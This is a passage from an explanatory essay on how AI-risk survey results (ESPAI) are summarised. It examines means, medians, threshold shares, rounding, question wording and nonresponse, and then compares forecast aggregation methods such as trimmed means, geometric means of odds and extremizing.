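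| Second quarter | 1% to 5% | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Third quarter | 5% to 20% | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| Next 20% | 20% to 70% | 5.0 to 10.1 |
| Highest 5% | 70% to 100% | 3.5 to 5.0 |

The half of respondents with the lowest answers contribute at most 1.5 of the 16.2 points in the mean. The quarter with the highest answers contribute between 10.0 and 13.6 points, or roughly 62% to 84% of the total.

The 66 respondents in the top 5%, those closest to certainty, account for between a fifth and a third of the mean. Removing them would lower the mean to between 11.8% and 13.4% and leave the median at 5%. Respondents who answered between 20% and 70% contribute more than the top 5% because there are four times as many of them. The mean is three times the median mainly because of these researchers, who think a catastrophe has perhaps a one-in-three chance.

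The bell curve on the log-odds scale gives a more exact guess, with about 8 points in the row from 20% to 70% and about 4 points in the top row. Its 95th percentile is 70%, the same as the survey's, although that figure wasn't used to choose the curve. The match is worse at the low end, where the curve's 5th percentile is a little over 0.1% and the survey's is zero, probably because some people with very small numbers in mind typed 0.

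### Why the lowest answers hardly differ in the mean

A respondent who changes their answer from one in a million to 1% makes it ten thousand times as large, but this raises the mean of 1,321 answers by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

About 330 respondents gave 1% or less, and even taken together, their exact answers barely affect the mean. It would be only 0.25 points higher if all of them had said 1% than if all had said 0%. Three or four people switching from 0% to 100% would raise it by about as much. Katja Grace's remark in the AI Impacts *FAQ* about the 0% and 1% answers rests on this arithmetic.

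The median and the share above a threshold are just as insensitive as the mean to differences among very low answers. The median treats every answer below 5% alike, and the share at 10% treats every answer below 10% alike. Moving from the mean to the median therefore reduces the effect of the high answers without making the result more sensitive to how low the low answers are. If one group has many people at 0.001% and another has the same number at 3%, the two can have identical medians and threshold shares, and means that differ by a percentage point or so.

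### What a threshold share counts

The share above a threshold does not depend on how far above it the answers are. With a threshold of 10%, a respondent who answers 10% counts the same as one who answers 100%, and a respondent who answers 9% does not count.

The three statistics are nevertheless closely related. Take the ten invented answers and work out the share of people at or above every possible cut-off from 0% to 100%. The share is 60% for cut-offs between 2% and 5%, 40% between 5% and 10%, 30% between 10% and 20%, 20% between 20% and 40%, and 10% between 40% and 80%. Above 80% it is zero. The average of these shares over all the cut-offs is 16.3%, the mean. The reason is that someone who answered 80% is included at 80 of every 100 cut-offs and someone who answered 5% is included at only five. The median is the cut-off at which the share falls from more than half to less than half.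 In symbols, with S(c) for the share of people at or above the cut-off c,

mean = the integral of S(c) from c = 0 to c = 1

The share of respondents above a single threshold is one point on the curve of shares across all thresholds, and the mean is the area under that curve. The part of the curve between 40% and 80%, where only one respondent answered above the threshold, contributes 4 of the mean's 16.3 percentage points.

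A single threshold share constrains the mean only fairly loosely. If a share s of people answered c or more, the mean is at least s × c (Markov's inequality), and it equals s × c when those people all answer exactly c and everyone else answers zero. The mean is at most s + (1 − s) × c. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% across the three versions of the question. That share is consistent with any mean from 5.1% to almost 56%.

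A second share helps a good deal. In the same round, 26% gave at least 25%, so 25% of respondents were between 10% and just under 25%. These figures guarantee a mean of at least

0.25 × 10% + 0.26 × 25% = 2.5% + 6.5% = 9.0%

and they allow at most about 37%. The actual mean was 18.2%, so there are another 9.2 points to explain. They have to come from people who answered above the lowest value for their group.

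- The 49% who answered less than 10% can add at most 4.9 points, if they all answered just under 10%. An average answer of 2.5% is more plausible for them, given that the group includes everyone who said zero, and it would add about 1.2 points.
- The 25% in the middle can add at most 3.75 points beyond the 2.5 already counted. Many of them probably answered exactly 10%, and if their average was 13%, they add about 0.75 points.
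- The 26% who answered 25% or more then have to supply the remaining 7.2 points or so, which puts their average at about 53%.

The assumed averages of 2.5% and 13% are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them. If the middle group averaged 16% instead of 13%, the top group would average 50%. Either way, about a quarter of the respondents account for roughly three quarters of the mean, much as in 2023. The figure "51% gave at least 10%" doesn't show how large this group is or how high its answers are.

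### Threshold shares and the median

The share of respondents at or above a threshold puts a bound on the median. If more than half of a group answered 5% or more, the median is at least 5%, and if less than half did, it is below 5%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a web page of survey results, gives the share of researchers at different levels of seniority who answered 5% or more for the "extremely bad" outcome. The question asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes.

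| Group | Share who gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% | at least 5% |
| More than 100 citations | 62.3% | at least 5% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56.3% | at least 5% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51.4% | at least 5% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% | below 5% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority made little difference, and the shares support this because they decline slowly with time in the field. A table of medians for the same groups could have made the drop to the most experienced group look much larger, because the median among those with 20 years' experience might be 3% or 2%, about half that of the other groups. We can't calculate any group's mean from these shares. If 48% of a group answered 5% or more, we know only that its mean is at least 2.4%.

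Grace and colleagues compared the answers that 559 people gave to the same question in 2022 with those of 2,704 people in 2023. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%.

The median stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 because the middle respondent in both years gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more and 38% gave 10% or more, so about a fifth were in that range. In 2022, 48% gave 10% or more, and the median would have reached 10% if about another 2% of respondents had done so. The share giving 10% or more therefore fell by ten points without changing the median. Between 2023 and 2024, a much smaller shift doubled the median for the general extinction question.

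The drop in the threshold share accounts for little of the drop in the mean. If ten in every hundred people had moved from exactly 10% to 5%, the mean would have fallen by half a point, but it fell by five. Most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the high answers, which can move the mean by several points without anyone crossing the 10% line. The detailed figures for 2023 fit this. Grace and colleagues report that only about one in ten people gave 25% or more to "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while about one in four gave 20% or more when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. The smaller number of high answers in the first format probably explains most of the difference between the two means.

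## Round numbers, zeros and question wording: where extreme answers come from

Nobody knows how much thought respondents give each answer in a survey like ESPAI. Grace and colleagues estimate that the typical respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole 2023 questionnaire, and the direct question about extinction came at the end. People who have to name a probability quickly tend to type a round number such as 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50, a pattern known as heaping. Someone who typed 50% may have meant "even odds" or "I have no idea", but the answer raises the mean by the same amount either way.

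### What a stated 0%, 5%, 50% or 99% may mean

The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied rounding in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). They used the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that asks for the probability of events such as living to a certain age. People may round because a simple number is easier to report, or because they have only a rough idea and a rough number conveys that. Manski and Molinari used each person's answers to many questions to infer how heavily that person rounds, then treated each answer as a range. A 50% from someone who only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100% could mean anything between 25% and 75%, while a 50% from someone who also gives answers like 3% and 62% probably means something very close to 50%.

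On the extinction question, an answer of 5% from someone who uses multiples of five means a probability between 2.5% and 7.5%. An answer of 10% from someone who uses only multiples of ten means a probability between 5% and 15%. These ranges overlap, so two people who answered 5% and 10% may hold the same view. Rounding errors largely cancel in the mean, because some people round up and others round down, but not in the median, which is the rounded answer of whoever is in the middle.

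An answer of 50% can also mean that a person has no estimate. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some people write 50% to express "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech often means that anything could happen. Such answers were more common when people had to write a number than when they could mark a point on a printed scale, and ESPAI respondents have to type a number.

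A respondent who answers 50% because they have no idea adds as much to the mean as ten people who answer 5%. If one in twenty ESPAI respondents did this in 2023, leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14.4% and leave the median at 5%. The one-in-twenty share is an assumption, since the published figures don't show why anyone chose 50%.

An answer of 0% may come from someone who thinks that extinction is impossible, that the risk is too small to bother with decimals, or that the question is silly. Respondents could skip nearly every question, but apparently not the one that asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, so anyone who objected to it had to enter something or leave the survey. When cleaning the data, Grace and colleagues also turned entries such as "<20" into 20, so someone who typed "<1" would count as 1%. This hardly affects the mean or the median, but it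 does affect averages based on log-odds.

Answers near 100% include considered views, such as Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but some may be mistakes. Grace and colleagues suspected that people had misunderstood another question in the 2023 survey, which asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Many more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% means that half the funding would have produced no progress at all, which few people can really believe. Elsewhere in the survey, 196 of the 2,778 respondents (7%) gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some typed a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years.

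The extinction questions are simpler, and the researchers report no such suspicion about them. AI Impacts also tests its questions beforehand on people who think aloud as they answer. But if one respondent in fifty had misread the general question as being about humanity's survival and typed 95%, those 26 people would account for 1.9 of the 16.2 points in the mean.

### How heaping doubled the median

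As calculated above, if about three in every hundred respondents to the general question had moved from 5% to 10% after 2023, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by 0.15 points. By the 2024 round, the median had doubled and the mean had risen by 2.1 points. A few people moving from one round number to the next could therefore explain the whole change in the median, but less than a tenth of the change in the mean.

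Increases further up the range could account for the rest. For instance, if one respondent in twenty had answered 50% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by two points and the median would not have changed. Chance may also have contributed.

The upper quartile seems to have moved in the same way as the median. Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 round as 1%, 10% and 25%, all round numbers. The 2023 quartiles were most likely 1%, 5% and 20%. Across all versions of the question, 26% of respondents in 2024 gave 25% or more, so the upper quartile only just reached 25%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 20% instead, the quartile would have been lower.

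We can estimate how much the median changed without the effect of rounding by assuming that people whose real estimate is between 5% and 10% answer with whichever is nearer. Everyone who answered 10% or more would then have a real estimate above 7.5%. This group made up 47% of respondents in 2023 and about 51% in 2024 (the 2024 figure covers all three versions of the question). On the bell curve in log-odds that fits the 2023 results, these shares imply real medians of about 6.4% and 7.9%. The real median would have risen by about a quarter, while the published median doubled.

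Heaping also means that "more than 10%" and "10% or more" describe very different numbers of people, though Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results. On the general question in 2023, 47% gave 10% or more. At least a quarter gave 20% or more, so at most 22% gave an answer from 10% to just under 20%, and most of those people probably typed exactly 10%. The share who gave more than 10% could therefore be as low as about 25%, and a journalist who writes "nearly half of researchers see a more than 10% chance" may be overstating it by a factor of almost two.

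### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

When ESPAI respondents divided 100% among five outcomes in 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, below the means of 14.4% to 19.4% on the direct questions. On the five-outcome question, respondents also had to assume that there will at some point be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence").

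The assumption in the question should raise the answers. If only very advanced AI could cause extinction, extinction must be at least as likely in a world where such AI exists as in one where it might never be built. A respondent could consistently give a lower number here only if they expected catastrophe from weaker systems or counted some forms of disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

Asking respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowers the high answers. Anyone who wants to put 60% on "extremely bad" has only 40% left for the other four outcomes and has to think about them. The question is also harder to misread when the five numbers must add up to 100.

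Question wording may also affect the answers of people with no opinion. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people who divide probability among listed outcomes tend towards equal shares. An equal split gives each of five outcomes 20%, but it gives "extinction" 50% when the only alternative is "no extinction". If one respondent in ten had no idea and split the probability equally, that group would add 5 points to the mean of a direct question but only 2 points to the mean for "extremely bad", which would explain three of the seven points between 16.2% and 9%.

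The 2022 results don't fit this explanation well. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14% that year, close to the 15.7% on the general direct question. In 2023 it fell to 9%, while the mean on the direct question barely changed. The format was the same in both years, so it can't account for the fall by itself. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the two original venues answered very similarly to everyone else. The cause of the fall isn't clear, so the size of the format effect is uncertain.

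Each respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes add up to 100%, so the five means do too, but the medians may not. Among respondents in academia, the medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from extremely good to extremely bad. These add up to only 75%, so they can't be read as a single forecast.

### Named causes and ready-made ranges

The version of the direct question that names human inability to control AI drew higher answers than the general version in both 2022 and 2023, although it describes a narrower event. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented this kind of error, the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and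 such a suspension, and gave higher numbers, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. People seem to judge a specific story more likely because it is easier to imagine.

Some ESPAI respondents may have read the question as taking loss of control for granted, and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans could no longer control AI. A higher answer would then be reasonable. Each respondent saw only one version, so none could notice a conflict between the two and correct it.

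Wording has an even larger effect on when researchers expect machines to outperform humans at every task. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, the combined answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. When it asked for the probability within given numbers of years, the answers implied 34 years.

Preset answer ranges can also change the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey that told people to assume AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and offered seven ranges, starting with "Under 5%" and "5–20%". If the 2023 ESPAI respondents had chosen from these ranges, the middle respondent, at 5%, would have ticked "5–20%", which the Harvard researchers would have recorded as its midpoint, 12.5%. The median would have been two and a half times as high without anyone changing their mind. On the bell curve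 used above, the mean would have risen by only about one percentage point.

### The experiment with lightning odds

The largest wording effect on record comes from Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the XPT. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, they asked college graduates in different ways how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. In one version, they first showed people the odds of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1-in-X". According to Grace and colleagues, answers in this version were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. An estimate of 5% lowered by six orders of magnitude would be one in 20 million.

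The new version added examples and asked for answers in "1-in-X" form. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or given them a number to start from. The "1-in-X" form makes tiny probabilities easy to write, because each further factor of ten takes only one more zero, whereas on a scale from 0 to 100 most people stop at 1 or 0. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change, or which set of answers was closer to what people believed.

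AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the effect does not undermine ESPAI. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. If 5% stood for a tiny probability, it would be unclear what the many answers of 10% and 50% stood for. Katja Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect. She would also expect people who have long thought about AI risk to have encountered other rare events and lowered their estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

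These are good arguments against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it up to 5%. They are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no number in mind until they read the question, so that its form helps shape their answer. AI researchers work with small numbers every day and may be less swayed than other graduates, but nobody has reported the same experiment with them.

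If examples affected only the less worried respondents, they could lower the median much more than the mean. Suppose the 53% of respondents who answered below 10% in 2023 had instead answered one in a million after reading about lightning, while everyone else kept their answer. The median would have been almost zero, but the mean would still have been above 14%.

### Who replies

ESPAI's response rates, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, are normal for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey of AI researchers that was sent to 99,516 people and offered no payment. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches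 the number who started the survey. 5.3% finished it, compared with 14% who reached the last question in ESPAI.

With a 15% response rate, the published figures are informative about the whole field only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. The field's mean for the general question could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every missing researcher had answered 0%, to 87%, if they had all answered 100%.

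AI Impacts compared public information on 369 people who replied to the survey and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. These are large differences, but most of the traits AI Impacts checked had little connection with people's views about advanced AI.

It is harder to check whether opinions themselves affect who replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts let people say why they declined. Only twelve did, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

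Suppose that researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share who would answer 10% or more would then be 31% instead of 47%. If people below 10% gave 2.5% on average, the true mean would be about 11.5%. The true median would be the 38th percentile of the answers received, which is between 1% and 5%. Even with this bias, the true mean would be more than twice the true median. A much smaller change in who replies could have moved the median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, when the response rate fell by a third.

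People who have thought a lot about AI risk might also be more likely to reply and to give higher answers, but the 2023 preprint has contradictory figures on the second point. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. In another table, the first group's median for that outcome is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

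The likely explanation is a printing error. In the same table, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome, and this figure may have been swapped with the 71%. With the swap reversed, combining 41% of the 1,113 people who had thought more with 34% of the 621 who had thought less gives 38.5%, close to the 38% that Grace and colleagues report for all respondents. A swap would also fit AI Impacts' later description of the difference as small.

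On the direct extinction questions, people who had thought more had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought less. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because slightly under half of a group with a median of 9% answered 10% or more, and in a group with a median of 5% that share can be only a few points lower. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

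### Whether the question invites alarming answers

Several critics argue that the survey would exaggerate the danger even if every invited researcher replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He declined his invitation after reading the questions. He objects in particular to those that require respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen.

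The survey's results count against parts of these objections. In 2023, the question with the assumption Dietterich dislikes produced a mean of 9%, lower than the mean for any of the direct questions, which don't make that assumption. Van Erven wants the mechanism spelled out, but when AI Impacts named one, loss of control, the answers went up. Still, Dietterich's refusal shows that some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions. His more basic complaint is that most respondents haven't done a careful risk analysis, and rewording the questions would not fix that.

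Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer such requests from strangers. She suspects that more junior people are more likely to reply because they get less e-mail. AI Impacts' figures for highly cited researchers support this, but its respondents' answers differed little by seniority.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for a probability at all. They think the format treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their own survey, in the summer of 2024, asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among the 3,718 answers, the most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Alignment and control made up 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% and disempowerment 1.0%.

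These results are compatible with ESPAI, since a researcher who puts extinction at 5% may well worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But the results show that few researchers name extinction as their main worry without being prompted, which can't be inferred from a mean of 16.2% or a median of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues are less convincing on variety, because the ESPAI answers run from 0% to 100%, and that variety is lost only when someone reports a single number.

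Grace replies to the critics that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents answer questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentions extinction. It assigns those questions at random and publishes the anonymised answers, so critics could compare the two halves to test whether thinking about everyday risks first changes the probability people give for extinction.

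## Trimmed means and averages of odds: when the near-zero answers dominate

Forecasting researchers also often combine probabilities with the trimmed mean or the geometric mean of odds. For the ten invented answers from the start, which have a mean of 16.3% and a median of 5%, the trimmed mean is 10.4%. The geometric mean of odds is between 0% and about 7%, depending on how we treat the one person who answered 0%.

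The trimmed mean and the geometric mean of odds differ because which answers count as extreme depends on the scale. The trimmed mean works in percentage points, where an answer of 80% is far from the rest, so it mostly limits the effect of the high answers. The geometric mean of odds works in log-odds, where the outliers are the near-zero answers, and it gives them far more influence.

### The trimmed mean

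To calculate a trimmed mean:

1. Sort the n answers from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a share α to drop at each end, such as 10%, and let k be α × n, rounded down.
3. Drop the k lowest and the k highest answers, and take the mean of the rest.

With x₁ for the lowest answer and xₙ for the highest, this is

trimmed mean = (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

Dropping 10% at each end of the ten answers removes the 0% and the 80%. The other eight add up to 83.1, so the trimmed mean is 10.4%. Dropping two at each end gives 7.2%, dropping three gives 5.5%, and dropping four leaves only the two middle answers, whose average is the median. The choice of α therefore determines where the trimmed mean falls between the ordinary mean and the median.

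Trimming removes as many low answers as high ones, but removing the high ones changes the mean much more here. Removing only the 80% answer would give a mean of 9.2%, while removing only the 0% answer would give 18.1%.

### The geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. To apply it to probabilities:

1. Turn each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p).
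2. Multiply the n odds together and take the nth root, which gives the pooled odds O.
3. Turn O back into a probability, O/(1 + O).

Averaging the log-odds and converting the result back is the same calculation. For the nine invented answers above zero, the base-10 log-odds add up to −10.37. If the person who said 0% had said 0.01% instead, that answer would add −4.00, bringing the total to −14.37. The average would then be −1.437, which corresponds to odds of 0.0365 and a probability of 3.5%.

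If the 0% is left as it is, the product of the odds is zero, so the result is zero whatever the other nine people said. If that person had said one in a million, the result would be 2.3%, and with one in a billion it would be 1.1%. Each time one person in a group of n makes their odds ten times smaller, the pooled odds shrink by a factor of 10^(1/n). In a group of ten, that is a cut of about 21%, and it can be repeated without limit.

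The respondent near zero affects the geometric mean of odds much as the 80% respondent affects the mean. Leaving out the 80% answer lowers the mean from 16.3% to 9.2%, and leaving out the one-in-a-million answer raises the geometric mean of odds from 2.3% to 6.6%. The 80% answer still affects the geometric mean of odds, which would fall to 1.3% without it.

One argument for averaging log-odds is that a tiny probability can carry a lot of information. Suppose one expert says 10% and a better-informed one says one in a thousand. The mean is about 5%. If the second expert says one in ten thousand instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%.

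Another argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and then both learn something that doubles their odds. Their answers become 18% and 67%. The geometric mean of odds moves from 25% to 40%, which is also a doubling of the odds. It therefore makes no difference whether we combine the answers before or after the news. With the plain mean, the order matters. The mean of the new answers is 42%, but doubling the odds of the old mean of 30% gives 46%.

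This property is less attractive than it looks. If one expert thought the news more likely than the other did, that expert has earned some credibility and should count for more afterwards. A rule that always gives both experts the same weight doesn't make this adjustment.

### What to do with a zero

An analyst who wants to average log-odds has to do something about the zeros. There are three common approaches. Replacing gives each zero a small positive value. Clipping sets a floor and moves every answer below it up to the floor. Dropping removes the people who answered zero. These are the results for the ten invented answers:

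| Treatment of the 0% answer | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| left as it is | 0% |
| replaced by one in a billion | 1.1% |
| replaced by one in a million | 2.3% |
| replaced by 0.01% | 3.5% |
| replaced by 0.1% | 4.4% |
| dropped | 6.6% |
| all answers below 1% clipped to 1% | 6.8% |

Even without the first row, the highest result is six times the lowest. With any of these replacements, or with the clipping, the plain mean stays between 16.3% and 16.5%.

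Dropping the 0% answers removes the most sceptical people and so raises the average. Replacing them requires guessing what respondents meant by 0%, which may be anything from "well under 1%" to "impossible". Clipping at 1% treats everyone below 1% alike, which defeats the main purpose of using log-odds. An answer of 100% causes the same problem in the other direction, because its odds are infinite. If a survey has both a 0% and a 100%, the product of the odds is undefined.

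None of these choices is clearly correct, so anyone who publishes a geometric mean of odds should report how many zeros there were, how they were handled, and what the result would be under at least one other rule. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a figure of 2% reflects the respondents' views or comes from the value the analyst substituted for zero.

Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid the problem because they record forecasts coarsely. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses forecasts on 166 geopolitical events, given to two decimals, so the smallest answer above zero was 0.01, or 1%. In one comparison of superforecasters' answers, the analysts changed 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9%. That is harmless for a question about next year's elections, where few people have a reason to distinguish 0.1% from one in a million, but some respondents asked about extinction do mean one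 in a million.

### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a combined probability away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. The usual formula is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number greater than 1. In log-odds, it is simply a multiplication by a. An average forecast of 70% becomes 84% with a = 2, and an average of 30% becomes 16%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this can help. The first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. If the best possible forecast is 90%, a forecaster can be at most ten points too high but up to ninety points too low, so the mean of many such forecasts is too close to 50%. The median avoids this problem if errors in both directions are equally common.

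The second reason also affects the median. Forecasters who know they are missing information move their answers towards 50% to be safe. Suppose ten people each say 60%, and each has a different piece of evidence. Each may be right to be cautious, but someone who had all ten pieces could justifiably be much more confident than 60%.

Both reasons assume that caution means staying near 50%. The formula makes small probabilities much smaller. With a = 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate it, the formula would turn the 2023 ESPAI median of 5% on the general question into 0.06% and the mean of 16.2% into 1.6%.

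But a person who knows little about extinction may not start from 50%. They may start from how rarely species like ours disappear, and move up from there when they hear arguments about AI. In that case, caution makes their answer too low. A more general version of extremizing pushes the average away from a chosen baseline b instead of from 50%:

new log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a value of about 1.73 for d in large groups, under the assumption that each further forecaster adds less information than the one before. Their setting was the estimation of quantities, and its use for log-odds is an extension. If the average is 5%, this factor gives very different results depending on the baseline:

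- With a baseline of 50%, the 5% becomes 0.6%.
- With a baseline of 1%, it becomes about 15%.
- With a baseline of one in a million, it becomes 99.3%.

As the last figure shows, extremizing a p(doom) average can move it in either direction. The result depends mostly on a baseline for which there is no data, so the figure is not a reliable forecast.

### Accuracy on questions with known outcomes

Researchers can compare these methods on questions whose outcomes are now known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

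In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their method averages the log-odds and then extremizes the average, and it beat several widely used alternatives. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) uses the same method with an extremizing factor of 2, which it attributes to a recommendation by Satopää and colleagues.

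Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on data from the first year of a forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, they looked for the value of the extremizing parameter a that gave the best Brier score. They grouped forecasters by self-rated expertise on each question.

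| Forecasters and average | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Before extremizing, the median was more accurate than the mean in both groups, but afterwards the mean was more accurate. As the theory predicts, the mean needed more extremizing than the median, and the less expert group needed more than the more expert one. But Baron and colleagues chose each value of a after they knew the outcomes, so the improvements are larger than a forecaster could expect on new questions. They also mention later cases in which the best a was below 1, meaning that the average was already too extreme.

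Averaging log-odds alone brings smaller gains. In a test with 44 superforecasters and 123 events, the plain mean scored 0.132 and the average of log-odds scored 0.128, where lower is better. A more elaborate model of how much information the forecasters shared scored 0.123.

The forecasting website Metaculus has far more questions. The figures below come from 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

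| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized (a = 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (a = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from a 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The 36% is the share of these questions whose answer turned out to be yes, which nobody could have known exactly in advance. The two values of *a* also come from hindsight.

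The geometric mean of odds scores better than the plain mean, but most of its advantage disappears once both are extremized. This is probably because Metaculus forecasters were underconfident, so any method that moved the result further from 50% would have scored better, as the geometric mean of odds usually does compared with the plain mean. The forecasters later became better calibrated, and the advantage shrank. On 330 more recent questions, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the mean 0.094.

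Giving recent forecasts extra weight also mattered more than the choice of average. Without that weighting, the mean's score worsened from 0.122 to 0.138, and switching to the geometric mean of odds improved it only to 0.130.

The choice of averaging method makes even less difference for AI forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems predict events, combined the forecasts of its three best models in several ways. The median and the trimmed mean both scored 0.197, and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.194. That difference of 0.003 is well within the margin of error of about 0.024.

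In *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) argue that the plain average becomes underconfident when the members of a group disagree a lot, and that dropping the lowest and highest forecasts corrects this. For groups whose members are overconfident and think alike, they recommend dropping the moderate forecasts and keeping the outer ones. They found that trimmed averages can beat the plain average in the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, in which economists spread their probability over a range of possible values for quantities such as inflation. That result doesn't transfer directly to a single yes-or-no probability such as p(doom).

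The plain mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't work for averages of log-odds, such as the geometric mean of odds. The guarantee can fail for these averages. Suppose one person says 50%, another says one in a million, and the event happens. Their individual scores average 0.625. The plain mean is 25%, which scores 0.56. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%, which scores 0.998, close to the worst possible score of 1.

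### From tournament questions to extinction

In the tournaments, events happened fairly often. In the superforecaster test, 23 of the 123 events took place, and on Metaculus more than a third of the questions resolved yes. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well a method handles probabilities in the middle of the range.

Brier score comparisons give little help in choosing between small probabilities. If the right forecast for an event is 2.3%, a forecast of 3.5% worsens the expected score by only 0.00014. The gap between the plain mean and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus was about forty times as large. A test would need hundreds of similar rare events to distinguish 2.3% from 3.5%. The Metaculus comparison couldn't have examined near-zero answers in any case, because it included only forecasts between 1% and 99%.

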